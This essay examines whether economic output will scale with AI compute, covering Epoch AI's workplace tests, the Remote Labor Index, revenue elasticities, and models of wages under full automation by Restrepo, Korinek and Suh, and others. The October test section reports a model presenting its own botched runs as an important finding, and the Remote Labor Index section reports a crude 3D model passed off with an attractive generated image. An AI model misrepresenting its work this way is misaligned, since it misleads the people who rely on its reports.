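Benchmarks usually have clear questions and answers that are easy to grade, whereas an employer has to decide whether to accept a report. Epoch AI has therefore tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand several parts of his job to AI models, which failed at all of them. In Epoch AI's account, Claude Opus 4.5 analysed data and wrote an article that looked fine but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do that job by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

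The larger test that followed in October used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research on data centres and planning experiments. According to Stewart, each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task, without human help.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues explain that this doesn't amount to 65% of an employee, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research topics, for instance, but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, so relying on its report would have been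 worse than having no report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and they also fell short of the employee standard.

Epoch is a demanding employer, and 11 tasks from one research organisation are a small sample. The test also gets harder as AI improves, because Epoch removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The benchmark will therefore tend to show AI failing at the work Epoch's staff still have to do.

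The chart task suggests how progress turns into output. A model that meets 65% of the requirements can help someone who is willing to correct its mistakes, but it does not replace anyone. Several rounds of improvement may produce no finished jobs before one more round brings the work up to standard and the employer can hand over the whole task. Output would then rise in steps as compute increased, and someone who saw only a flat stretch could easily conclude that more compute was useless.

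### Freelance projects and the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs from projects that freelancers had completed for clients, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version at least as good. The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average.

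When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave these rates for newer models:

| Model | Automation rate | Usual spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |

Fable 5 has since had two successors, so the current rate is probably higher. The increase is large, but not all of it comes from better models, because the researchers also gave the agents better tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the money ran out. They found that the critic helped turn a bigger budget into better work. They haven't yet measured how much each additional dollar buys, and the argument about compute depends on that figure.

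If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted project would have cost $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $600 for a freelancer. On the same assumption, each accepted project from Opus 4.8 would have cost $600. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers set the limits high enough that most projects didn't reach them, but they leave out the time the client would spend rejecting five bad results for each good one.

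Human graders were essential. The researchers adjusted an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, when the true figure was 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture made by an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated score can show that a model has improved but may greatly exaggerate how much usable work it does.

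Project length made little difference to how well agents did; if anything, they did slightly better on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. The half-life calculation, in which an agent's chance of success halves with each further stretch of work, therefore doesn't carry over from software to freelance work in general. Enabling agents to work for longer won't be enough if they lack a particular skill that the job requires.

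### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, also compares AI with professionals, but AI does far better on it. Its tasks are well specified and come from occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Only weeks later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Models have improved greatly since then, but the comparison is still useful because the systems date from about the same period.

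Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks in each test. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files and require a document, a spreadsheet or something similar. The freelance projects often require specialised design software and produce something a client can inspect closely, such as a design for a ring or a bathroom. An economy includes both kinds of work, so neither number measures the share of all work that AI can do.

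Kan and colleagues think GDPval is wrong to choose its fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking the best models, but a study of whether the whole economy's output will rise with compute has to include property agents and civil servants, because AI may be doing little for them.

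### Revenue has kept pace with compute

Customers' spending on AI reflects all the tasks they use it for, including new ones. Stewart reports that in October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Six leading Chinese developers together had about a tenth as much revenue as the two American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic was therefore taking in roughly $1.60 for every dollar it spent on compute, before staff and other costs.

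The growth rates are more informative. The leading developers' revenue has recently been growing about fivefold a year, according to Li and Bye, while Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. Dividing the logarithms gives the elasticity:

log 5 ÷ log 4 = 1.2

log 5 ÷ log 3 = 1.5

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, and using that growth as the measure of compute gives an output elasticity of about 1.05. All three elasticities are at least five times Shulman's historical estimate of one-fifth and dozens of times what Merali's 2025 experiment implies for an individual worker.

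These findings are compatible because Merali gave each person a fixed job and changed the model, whereas revenue also rises when more people start using AI, when they use it for more things, and when a model becomes good enough to take on a task for the first time. Extra compute lets a company serve that added demand. This is much closer to how output is supposed to scale with compute, and it supports Shulman's expectation that the return on each doubling would rise as computers took on more kinds of task.

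But the elasticities don't prove that compute causes the revenue. Developers also buy more chips because their revenue is growing. And revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

It is also unclear how long revenue can keep up. If fivefold growth continues, the leading developers will be earning roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that the chips built by then would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if 20% of their compute served paying customers at current prices. Prices are unlikely to stay the same, and if they halved, revenue from the same amount of compute would also halve.

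### What shows up in GDP

The clearest sign of AI in the national accounts so far is the money spent on building it. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That spending would count towards GDP even if the chips sat idle. Epoch also estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the US. This sizeable correction also reflects sales of chips rather than the work done on them.

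Estimates of the effect on everyone else's productivity are mainly forecasts. Merali multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), the average gain on those tasks over the next decade (175%) and labour's share of their cost (57%), which gives about 20% more output after ten years, or 1.8% a year. That would be a large effect for a single technology, but far less than proportional to compute, because Merali assumes that models keep improving at a rate that accompanied a sixfold increase in training compute every year. Merali also assumes a fixed list of tasks in the economy, so the forecast leaves out any new work that cheap AI makes worthwhile.

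## If AI could do every job, would the economy grow in step with compute?

Merali's forecast assumes that AI can affect about a fifth of tasks. Restrepo worked out what would happen if AI could do all of them and the supply of compute kept growing. Output would eventually grow at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, but his conclusions follow mathematically from his assumptions, so the question is whether those assumptions are realistic.

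### Work done by people or by compute

The model divides the economy into a long but finite list of kinds of work. The amount done of each kind is:

X = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing that work, each of whom does one unit. Q is the compute assigned to it, and α, the compute-equivalent of labour, is the compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 4, 400 units of compute do as much as 100 people. If no amount of compute could do one person's work, α is infinite and only people contribute.

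A production function F turns all these amounts into output, Y = F(X₁, X₂, …). Restrepo doesn't need to know its exact form. He assumes that more work of any kind raises output, that adding to one kind alone brings diminishing returns, and that doubling every kind doubles output (constant returns to scale).

The model has two premises:

1. α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and settles at a fixed level.
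2. The total amount of compute is finite at any time but grows without limit.

Under the first premise, α can be very large, and it may be for work where people value a human touch. But Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, object that it is hard to say how much compute would be equivalent to an athlete, because people watch athletes for being human. They don't think this undermines the conclusion about growth, because AI would only have to do enough tasks for output to grow indefinitely, and people could still play sport.

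### Adding people and chips together

Suppose compute has become so plentiful that AI does at least part of every kind of work. If a person then does one unit of work with an α of 4, four units of compute become free for something else. For the economy as a whole, that person is worth the same as four units of compute, so people and chips can be added up:

total resources = Q + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …

Q here is all the compute in the economy. Because of constant returns, doubling the total makes it possible to double every kind of work, and therefore output. Output is proportional to the total:

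Y = A × (Q + compute-equivalent of labour)

A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, so it is also the price of that unit. People are most useful in whichever work they can do that has the highest α, because that saves the most compute. Each person earns A times that α.

Restrepo's long-run economy adds the contributions of people and compute, which is a large change from today's economy. In Hanson's textbook equation, labour and capital are multiplied, so more machines make each worker more productive, but machines without workers produce nothing. In Restrepo's economy, an extra chip adds the same amount of output however many people there are.

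### Two tasks and a hundred workers

A small example shows how the economy gets there. Suppose there are only two tasks and output is:

Y = √(X₁ × X₂)

AI needs 1 unit of compute to replace one person on the first task and 4 units on the second. Any of the 100 workers can do either task. Without AI, output is highest, at 50, when 50 workers do each task, and the wage is 0.5.

With 1,000 units of compute, the workers all do the second task, where each saves 4 units. Total resources are 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 1,400. The best plan is to put half into each task, which gives 700 units of the first task and 175 of the second:

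Y = √(700 × 175) = 350

A = 350 ÷ 1,400 = 0.25

Wage = 0.25 × 4 = 1

Total wages are 100, or 29% of output. The same method works for any amount of compute from 400 upwards. Below that, AI isn't yet worth using on the second task.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 50 workers on each task |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | AI on task 1, workers on task 2 |
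| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | AI on task 1, workers on task 2 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 1 | 29% | AI on task 1 and 43% of task 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 4% | AI on task 1 and 92% of task 2 |

The elasticity of output with respect to compute rises as compute grows. Between 100 and 400 units, compute quadruples but output only doubles, an elasticity of one-half, because AI does only one of the two tasks. Between 1,000 and 10,000 units the elasticity is about 0.87, and for the next tenfold increase it would be 0.98. Shulman expects this pattern as computers take on more kinds of work.

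Wages double and then stop rising, even as output grows thirteenfold. In this example, wages depend only on the relative amounts of compute the two tasks require. If better software halved both amounts, 1,000 units of compute would produce 600 instead of 350, but the wage would still be 1. If the compute required for the second task alone fell from 4 to 1, the wage would drop to 0.5, its level before AI. Workers in this economy therefore have less to fear from general improvements in AI than from AI catching up in the work where people are comparatively strongest.

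### Why AI doesn't leave the second task to people

With up to 400 units of compute, AI does only the first task and leaves the second to people, as comparative advantage seems to suggest it should. Beyond that, AI does some of the second task too, because people can do only 100 units of it. If AI never helped with it, 10,000 units of compute would raise output only to √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, instead of 2,600. Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the paper, asks what good a world would be with an abundance of bread and no wine. In trade theory, too, a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods while the smaller one specialises.

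The same logic applies to all bottleneck work. If only people did some essential task, its value would rise as everything else multiplied, until the task was worth spending compute on. AI would therefore end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task it is able to do.

If AI could never do the second task, output would keep growing only half as fast as compute. At 10,000 units, the wage would be 5 and still rising, and workers would keep half of all income. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gets a similarly lasting labour share by assuming that some essential physical tasks can't be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a different obstacle, the cost of having people verify what AI does. It argues that adding agents without enough human oversight would produce "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but depletes the economy's capital.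 In the example, checking would be the second task. Restrepo's result therefore fails if even one bottleneck task can be done only by people.

Supplementary work has no such effect. Suppose AI could do an hour of pottery for 4 units of compute, worth 0.25 each, but customers value an extra hour at only 0.6. Nobody would spend compute worth 1 on it, so potters would keep their jobs and earn 0.6. Restrepo points out that people keep doing such work because it pays too little to be worth automating. These jobs may be secure, but they can never pay more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

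Under Restrepo's definition, work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would offer for it as they get more of everything else. An economy can survive without pottery, but pottery would count as a bottleneck if people's offers for a handmade bowl kept rising without limit. The slides discuss this possibility for art and sport. Restrepo finds it hard to think of anything with mainly cultural value that would be a bottleneck, and adds that even an infinitely valued art form would support rising wages for only a select few.

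### Why constant returns matter

Without constant returns, output would grow more slowly than compute even if AI did all the work. Suppose production also needs a mineral in fixed supply, and the production function has an exponent of 0.1 on the mineral and 0.9 on everything made with compute. Multiplying compute by 10 would then multiply output by 10⁰·⁹, or about 7.9. Multiplying compute by 100 would multiply output by about 63.

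Thompson and colleagues consider constant returns a strong assumption for this reason, citing rare earth minerals as something that people's work can't readily replace. They also have doubts about the demand side, because F covers both how the economy makes things and how much people value them. When people's incomes double, they shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment rather than buying twice as much of everything, and they may want no more of some goods at all. Restrepo anticipates part of this objection, suggesting that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. This is plausible for energy, but it would take a great deal of progress to make it true of every material.

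### How much compute are the world's workers worth?

In the model, the labour share can't be higher than the share of human work in total resources:

labour share ≤ compute-equivalent of labour ÷ (Q + compute-equivalent of labour)

It is an upper limit because people in supplementary jobs earn less than their compute-equivalent.

We can estimate the number of workers in this formula from the global unemployment rate, which is about 4.9%, or 186 million people, according to UN News (2026). This implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. If each is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, together they are equivalent to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Bara cites an estimate of about 10²² FLOP/s for the world's AI compute in 2025, or about 1/360 of that. Epoch AI's count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents roughly agrees, since at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each they total more than 1.5 ×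 10²² FLOP/s.

If compute grows 3.3 times a year, its average rate since 2022 according to Epoch AI, it will catch up in about five years:

log 360 ÷ log 3.3 = 4.9 years

At that point the labour share could be at most 50%. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's plausible range and for slower growth of 2.5 times a year.

| Compute-equivalent of one worker | Years to catch up at 3.3 times a year | Years to catch up at 2.5 times a year | Highest possible labour share after ten years at 3.3 times a year |
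|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.002% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4.9 | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 8.8 | 11.4 | 19% |

A ten-thousandfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the date by less than eight years at the faster rate, because compute has been growing so fast. The slower rate may be the better guide, since it matches the growth in new chips since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

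These are not forecasts of when workers will lose half of their income. The formula applies only once AI can do every kind of bottleneck work, which requires software as well as hardware. For 2025 it gives an upper limit of 99.7%, which is not useful for describing an economy where people still did nearly all the work. The model also leaves out buildings and ordinary machines, whose owners receive a substantial part of national income today.

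The compute needed to do a job can also differ a lot from the computation in a brain. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 uses 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for an hour's worth of software work, or about 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when spread over the hour. At the low end of this range, the world's AI chips in 2025 already had as much compute as 3.6 billion such workers would need. Other jobs, perhaps including many physical ones, could need far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model depends on the compute needed for the hardest thing a person can usefully do, so a figure based on easy tasks would be too low.

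Two practical corrections partly cancel out. Chips running language models reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed, which would delay the date by 1 to 2.5 years at the faster growth rate. But chips can run 168 hours a week, while most people work about 40, which would bring the date forward by a little over a year.

The second premise, that compute grows without limit, can't be literally true. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s. If it grew 3.3 times a year from 10²² FLOP/s, it would reach that ceiling in 62 years. Growth in compute would have to slow long before then, but the labour share would be tiny well before compute neared the ceiling.

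### Short of chips or short of software

Restrepo describes two extreme ways the transition to this economy could happen. In a compute-limited transition, people know how to automate a task before they have enough chips to make it worthwhile. In an algorithm-limited transition, there are already enough chips, and companies automate each task as soon as the software works.

The table of the two-task economy shows a compute-limited transition. AI first takes over the task that needs less compute, workers gradually move to the other task, and the wage never falls. In a larger economy with many skills, total wages still rise continuously, but one group's wages can fall temporarily while AI takes over one of its tasks.

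To get an algorithm-limited transition, suppose the economy already has 10,000 units of compute but no useful AI. Software for the first task arrives, and later software for the second:

| | Output | Wage | Value of a unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI can do task 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| AI can do both tasks | 2,600 | 1 | 0.25 |

The first breakthrough multiplies wages by ten, to 5, because the 100 workers are now the only people who can do something the whole economy needs. The second cuts their pay by 80% while output more than doubles. They still earn twice as much as they did before AI, and Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up below their pre-AI level if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. But a worker who took out a mortgage when the wage was 5 could still struggle to repay it.

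Breakthroughs would affect different groups of workers at different times. Workers whose jobs AI couldn't yet do would earn large wage premiums, then lose them suddenly once it could. High and rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that it is safe from AI.

Thompson and colleagues expect compute to hold back some tasks and software to hold back others. They also warn that automation can remain too expensive long after it becomes possible. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images, which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a cost would fall by a factor of about a million in five and a half years, compared with twenty years if it halved annually. The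 actual delay will be longer, because a working system has to be installed and maintained as well as supplied with tokens.

The price of compute is one way to tell the two cases apart. In a purely compute-limited transition, each unit of compute becomes less valuable as chips accumulate. When new software arrives in the example, the value of a unit jumps from 0.05 to 0.25. GPU rental prices rose in early 2026 even though the supply of chips was growing, which suggests that developers were finding new uses for chips faster than manufacturers could add them. No model has met Epoch's standard for an employee, so software also seems to be the constraint in at least some office work. Neither observation rules out a shortage of chips. Restrepo suggests that a few very valuable applications could use so much compute that AI would spread slowly through the rest of the economy.

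### When AI does the science too

So far, output has grown only because compute has. Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does scientific research, which makes everything else more productive. He multiplies output by a level of technology, Z, which improves like this:

growth rate of Z = research done ÷ Zᵝ

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 2, then every time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes four times as much research. When people do the research, technology can keep growing only if the number of researchers does, so population growth sets the long-run pace. When AI does it, the pace depends on compute:

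growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by about 30%. Compute contributes 20 percentage points by doing more work and another 10 by improving technology. Output then grows faster than compute, even if the human population is shrinking.

Each unit of compute can either improve technology through research or produce things to consume today, so compute has to be divided between the two. Restrepo derives the best long-run division. With β at 2, a standard assumption about how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and little discounting of the future, about a third of all compute should go to research. If technology lags behind what the available research capacity could achieve, the share should start higher and then fall.

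Restrepo concludes that AI research doesn't necessarily cause an explosion in growth, since that would require an explosion in compute. This depends on his assumption that compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. In reality, companies buy chips with money that the economy produces. If a fixed share of output went into making more compute, better technology would raise output, which would pay for more compute, which would improve technology again. Under the model's own equations, growth would then keep accelerating. Thompson and colleagues also criticise the assumption, but they argue that compute might grow more slowly if chips stop improving. Both possibilities are good reasons to follow their recommendation that economists model the production of compute instead of taking it as given.

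### What if there is always a harder task?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the same kind of equation in a different way, but they also find conditions under which wages rise forever. They divide jobs into tasks much smaller than the duties in a job description and rank these tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. A frontier moves steadily up the ranking. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it.

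Tasks in this model are complements, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. As the frontier moves up, the economy becomes more productive, which raises wages by making the tasks that remain for people more valuable. But the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers wages.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks are strong complements. Their equations give these results, with output and wages both set to 1 before automation:

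| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by about 85% as the automated share goes from 83% to 91%. From then on, output is A × (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, as in Restrepo's long run. Wages collapse before AI can do everything because, once only a few tasks are left for people, there are more than enough workers to do them, and the other workers have to compete with machines.

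In this example the amount of capital stays fixed. When people can save and build more machines, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. More machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer by comparison and push wages up again. Korinek and Suh calculate how high wages could go with unlimited capital. For moderately complementary tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the ceiling is:

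highest wage = A ÷ (share of tasks not automated)²

The ceiling is 100 times A when 90% of tasks are automated and 10,000 times A when 99% are. At 100% it drops to A, because no tasks are left that only people can do. The last few tasks are worth an enormous amount to workers as a group, but workers lose all of that value when the last one is automated.

Whether wages rise forever therefore depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, there is no limit, and AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Output and wages both grow indefinitely, at about the pace of rich countries over the past century. In the second and third, there is a limit, which AI reaches after 20 years in one and five years in the other, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The economy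 grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, and wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once investment has caught up.

Even with an endless supply of harder tasks, wages eventually collapse if the distribution of task difficulty has too thin a tail. With too few tasks far up the ranking, automation outpaces investment.

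Restrepo rules out Korinek and Suh's first scenario by assuming that the list of tasks is finite. If AI can eventually do each task on a finite list, it will eventually be able to do them all. In Korinek and Suh's first scenario, AI can also eventually do any particular task, but there are always more tasks it can't yet do. Restrepo therefore agrees with Korinek and Suh about most of the economics but disagrees about whether human work is finite.

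Restrepo's assumption seems more natural for work that is hard only because of the thinking it takes. Korinek and Suh note, citing Carlsmith, that a brain does a finite amount of computation each second. There should therefore be an upper limit to how much compute an hour of human thought can require. New occupations don't obviously raise that limit. Prompt engineering is a new job, but Korinek and Suh point out that it consists of old activities such as reading a text, judging it and deciding whether to try again.

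A second reason some tasks might never be automated is that a society could decide to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even when machines could do those jobs. For wages to keep rising, people would have to stick to that decision while the cost of not using machines grew every year.

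## Would people still earn a living if AI were better at everything?

Laws could reserve some jobs for people, but most workers would have to compete with AI for the rest. Economists often point out that people would still find work because of comparative advantage, but that doesn't determine how much the work would pay.

### What comparative advantage settles

In the earlier example, the AI can produce ten contracts or twenty pages of translation in an hour, and the person can produce one contract or ten pages. The person should do the translating, because for every ten pages she takes over from the AI, the two of them can write four more contracts.

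Her hour of translating saves half an hour of AI time, so nobody will pay her more than half an hour of AI time costs:

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most she can earn in an hour of translating | Most she can earn in an hour of writing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | $100 |
| $100 | $50 | $10 |
| $10 | $5 | $1 |

She should translate in all three cases, because comparative advantage depends only on how good she and the AI are at the two jobs. Her pay also depends on the price of AI time, and at $10 an hour she could not live on it in a rich country.

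Comparative advantage doesn't always decide who does the work, either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that a company may give AI a step that a person does more cheaply, however large the person's advantage, because of the steps before and after it. Suppose AI drafts a report, a person looks up one figure, and AI then finishes the report. If AI does all three steps, the company may need to check only the final result, which can save more than the person's skill at looking things up is worth.

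### Smith's argument from scarce compute

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, because AI needs compute and people don't. As long as compute is limited, he says, its owners will put it to its most valuable uses and leave other work to people.

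Suppose a given amount of compute can produce either $1,000 worth of medical advice or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of advice in the same time. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. So the AI does the engineering and the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Smith adds that if AI raised the average income to $10 million a year, people would readily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

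The example works only if there is too little compute for both jobs. If chips became so plentiful that the same amount of compute rented for $100, the patient could get $1,000 worth of advice for $100, and a doctor whose advice is worth $200 couldn't compete even by working for free.

Smith replies that no amount of compute would have this effect. He argues that more AI makes society richer and that a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do, so the opportunity cost of using AI rises without limit. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. In the two-task economy, the value of an extra unit of compute fell from 0.5 to 0.25 as the supply grew from 100 units to 400, then stayed at 0.25 however rich the economy became. Because compute kept this constant value, wages stopped growing but didn't fall to zero.

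### How the price of compute caps pay

Siqi Zhu, a researcher at the University of Illinois (and not the Louis Zhu who studied token prices), expresses the limit on pay as a formula in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (2026):

highest hourly wage = λ × k × r

An accelerator rents for r per hour, an hour of an agent's work takes k accelerator-hours, and λ agent-hours produce as much as one hour of the person's work. If the person asks for more than λkr per hour, the employer can save money by renting accelerators instead.

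Zhu's example is a junior paralegal who reviews contracts. About 80% of the job is extracting clauses, marking up contracts against templates and writing summaries, all of which AI can do. The rest is judging which problems to pass on to someone more senior. Zhu assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that an hour of the agent's work takes one H100-hour, and that the agent and the paralegal are equally productive. The paralegal can then charge at most $2 an hour for the routine work. If a small model that needs a twentieth as much compute is good enough, the limit falls to 10 cents.

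Suppose the paralegal used to earn $30 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $1,200. At $2 an hour, the 32 hours of routine work would bring in $64. To make up the difference, the paralegal would have to earn $142 an hour for the other eight hours. Zhu contrasts this with a senior lawyer who spends only 30% of the time on work AI can do and the rest on strategy, clients and court appearances. That lawyer's pay might well rise, because cheap research and drafting make the remaining work more productive.

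H100s have become more expensive than Zhu assumed. In mid-October 2026 they rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The value of k is much less certain. GPT-5 uses 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for an hour's worth of software work, by Epoch AI's figures, and chips running language models reach 5 to 30% of their rated speed. Together, these ranges put k between 0.01 and 3.3 H100-hours, which would cost between 3 cents and $9 at the October transaction price.

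Employers pay more than the rent of a chip, however. AI companies add their own charges, some attempts fail, and somebody has to check the results. With all of this included, an hour's worth of engineering from Claude Fable 5.2 came to about $54 in the earlier calculation, roughly twenty times what the formula gives for one H100-hour. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, allow for checking by comparing the wage with the cost of compute plus the wages of whoever reviews and corrects the AI's work. The limit on pay then becomes:

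highest hourly wage = cost of compute ÷ (1 − hours of review per hour of work)

If the compute costs $10, including failed attempts, and review takes six minutes for each hour of work, the limit is about $11. It rises to $20 if review takes 30 minutes and to $100 if it takes 54 minutes. If review takes as long as the work, there is no limit. The paralegal may therefore be safer than Zhu's $2 suggests, but only until AI becomes reliable enough to need less review.

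People might also earn more than an equally skilled AI costs if they work together better than AIs do. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy where all-human and all-AI companies can sometimes compete side by side. When they do, a worker's wage divided by a machine's rent equals output per member in the best human company divided by output per member in the best AI company.

### Tabarrok's case that labour keeps its value

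In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok notes that machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60% of GDP, as they did then. He thinks four effects have made up for the lost jobs. Automation makes people richer, so they buy more of everything, including things that take a lot of labour. It also encourages investment in equipment that makes workers more productive. Some new machines replace older machines instead of people, as tractors replaced horse-drawn ploughs. Automation also creates new kinds of work.

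Tabarrok also points out that low-skilled workers have already competed with huge numbers of more capable people. Over the past three centuries, population growth, better transport and global communications added tens or hundreds of millions of people to each worker's labour market. Low-skilled workers' incomes rose anyway, which he at first attributed to comparative advantage.

Readers objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not wages high enough to buy food. Charles Dillon likewise writes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no law of economics ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. In a follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok wrote that comparative advantage had not been the main reason incomes rose, and that technology and capital had grown faster than the number of workers. He now relied more on the claim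 that AI and people are imperfect substitutes.

Tabarrok uses "perfect substitute" to mean one that replaces people at the same rate in every task. An AI that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other. Labour economists put their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one group can replace the other, at just under 2. For perfect substitutes, it is infinite.

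Suppose the elasticity between people and AI workers is exactly 2. A simple production function with that property is:

output = (√people + √AI workers)²

| AI workers per person | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1% |

The hundredfold rise in wages supports Tabarrok's claim about wages. But workers' share of income falls to 1%, so the stable share he observes in history could not continue. Imperfect substitution can make people much richer while nearly all the income goes to the owners of AI.

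The elasticity also probably wouldn't stay at 2. In Restrepo's model, AI replaces people at different rates in different tasks, so it isn't a perfect substitute by Tabarrok's definition. But wages still stop growing once AI does part of every bottleneck task.

Tabarrok names two developments that would undermine his argument. Robots might become good at physical work while AI's intelligence stagnated, which would make AI more like a perfect substitute for human workers without bringing much new technology. Or people might spend most of their money on something only AI can make, such as status goods in a virtual world.

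### Barnett's case that wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, agrees that human labour would keep some value. But he thinks wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. His starting point is a standard equation for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is technology. Barnett assumes that AI can do any job, so he counts AI workers as part of L. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

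wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

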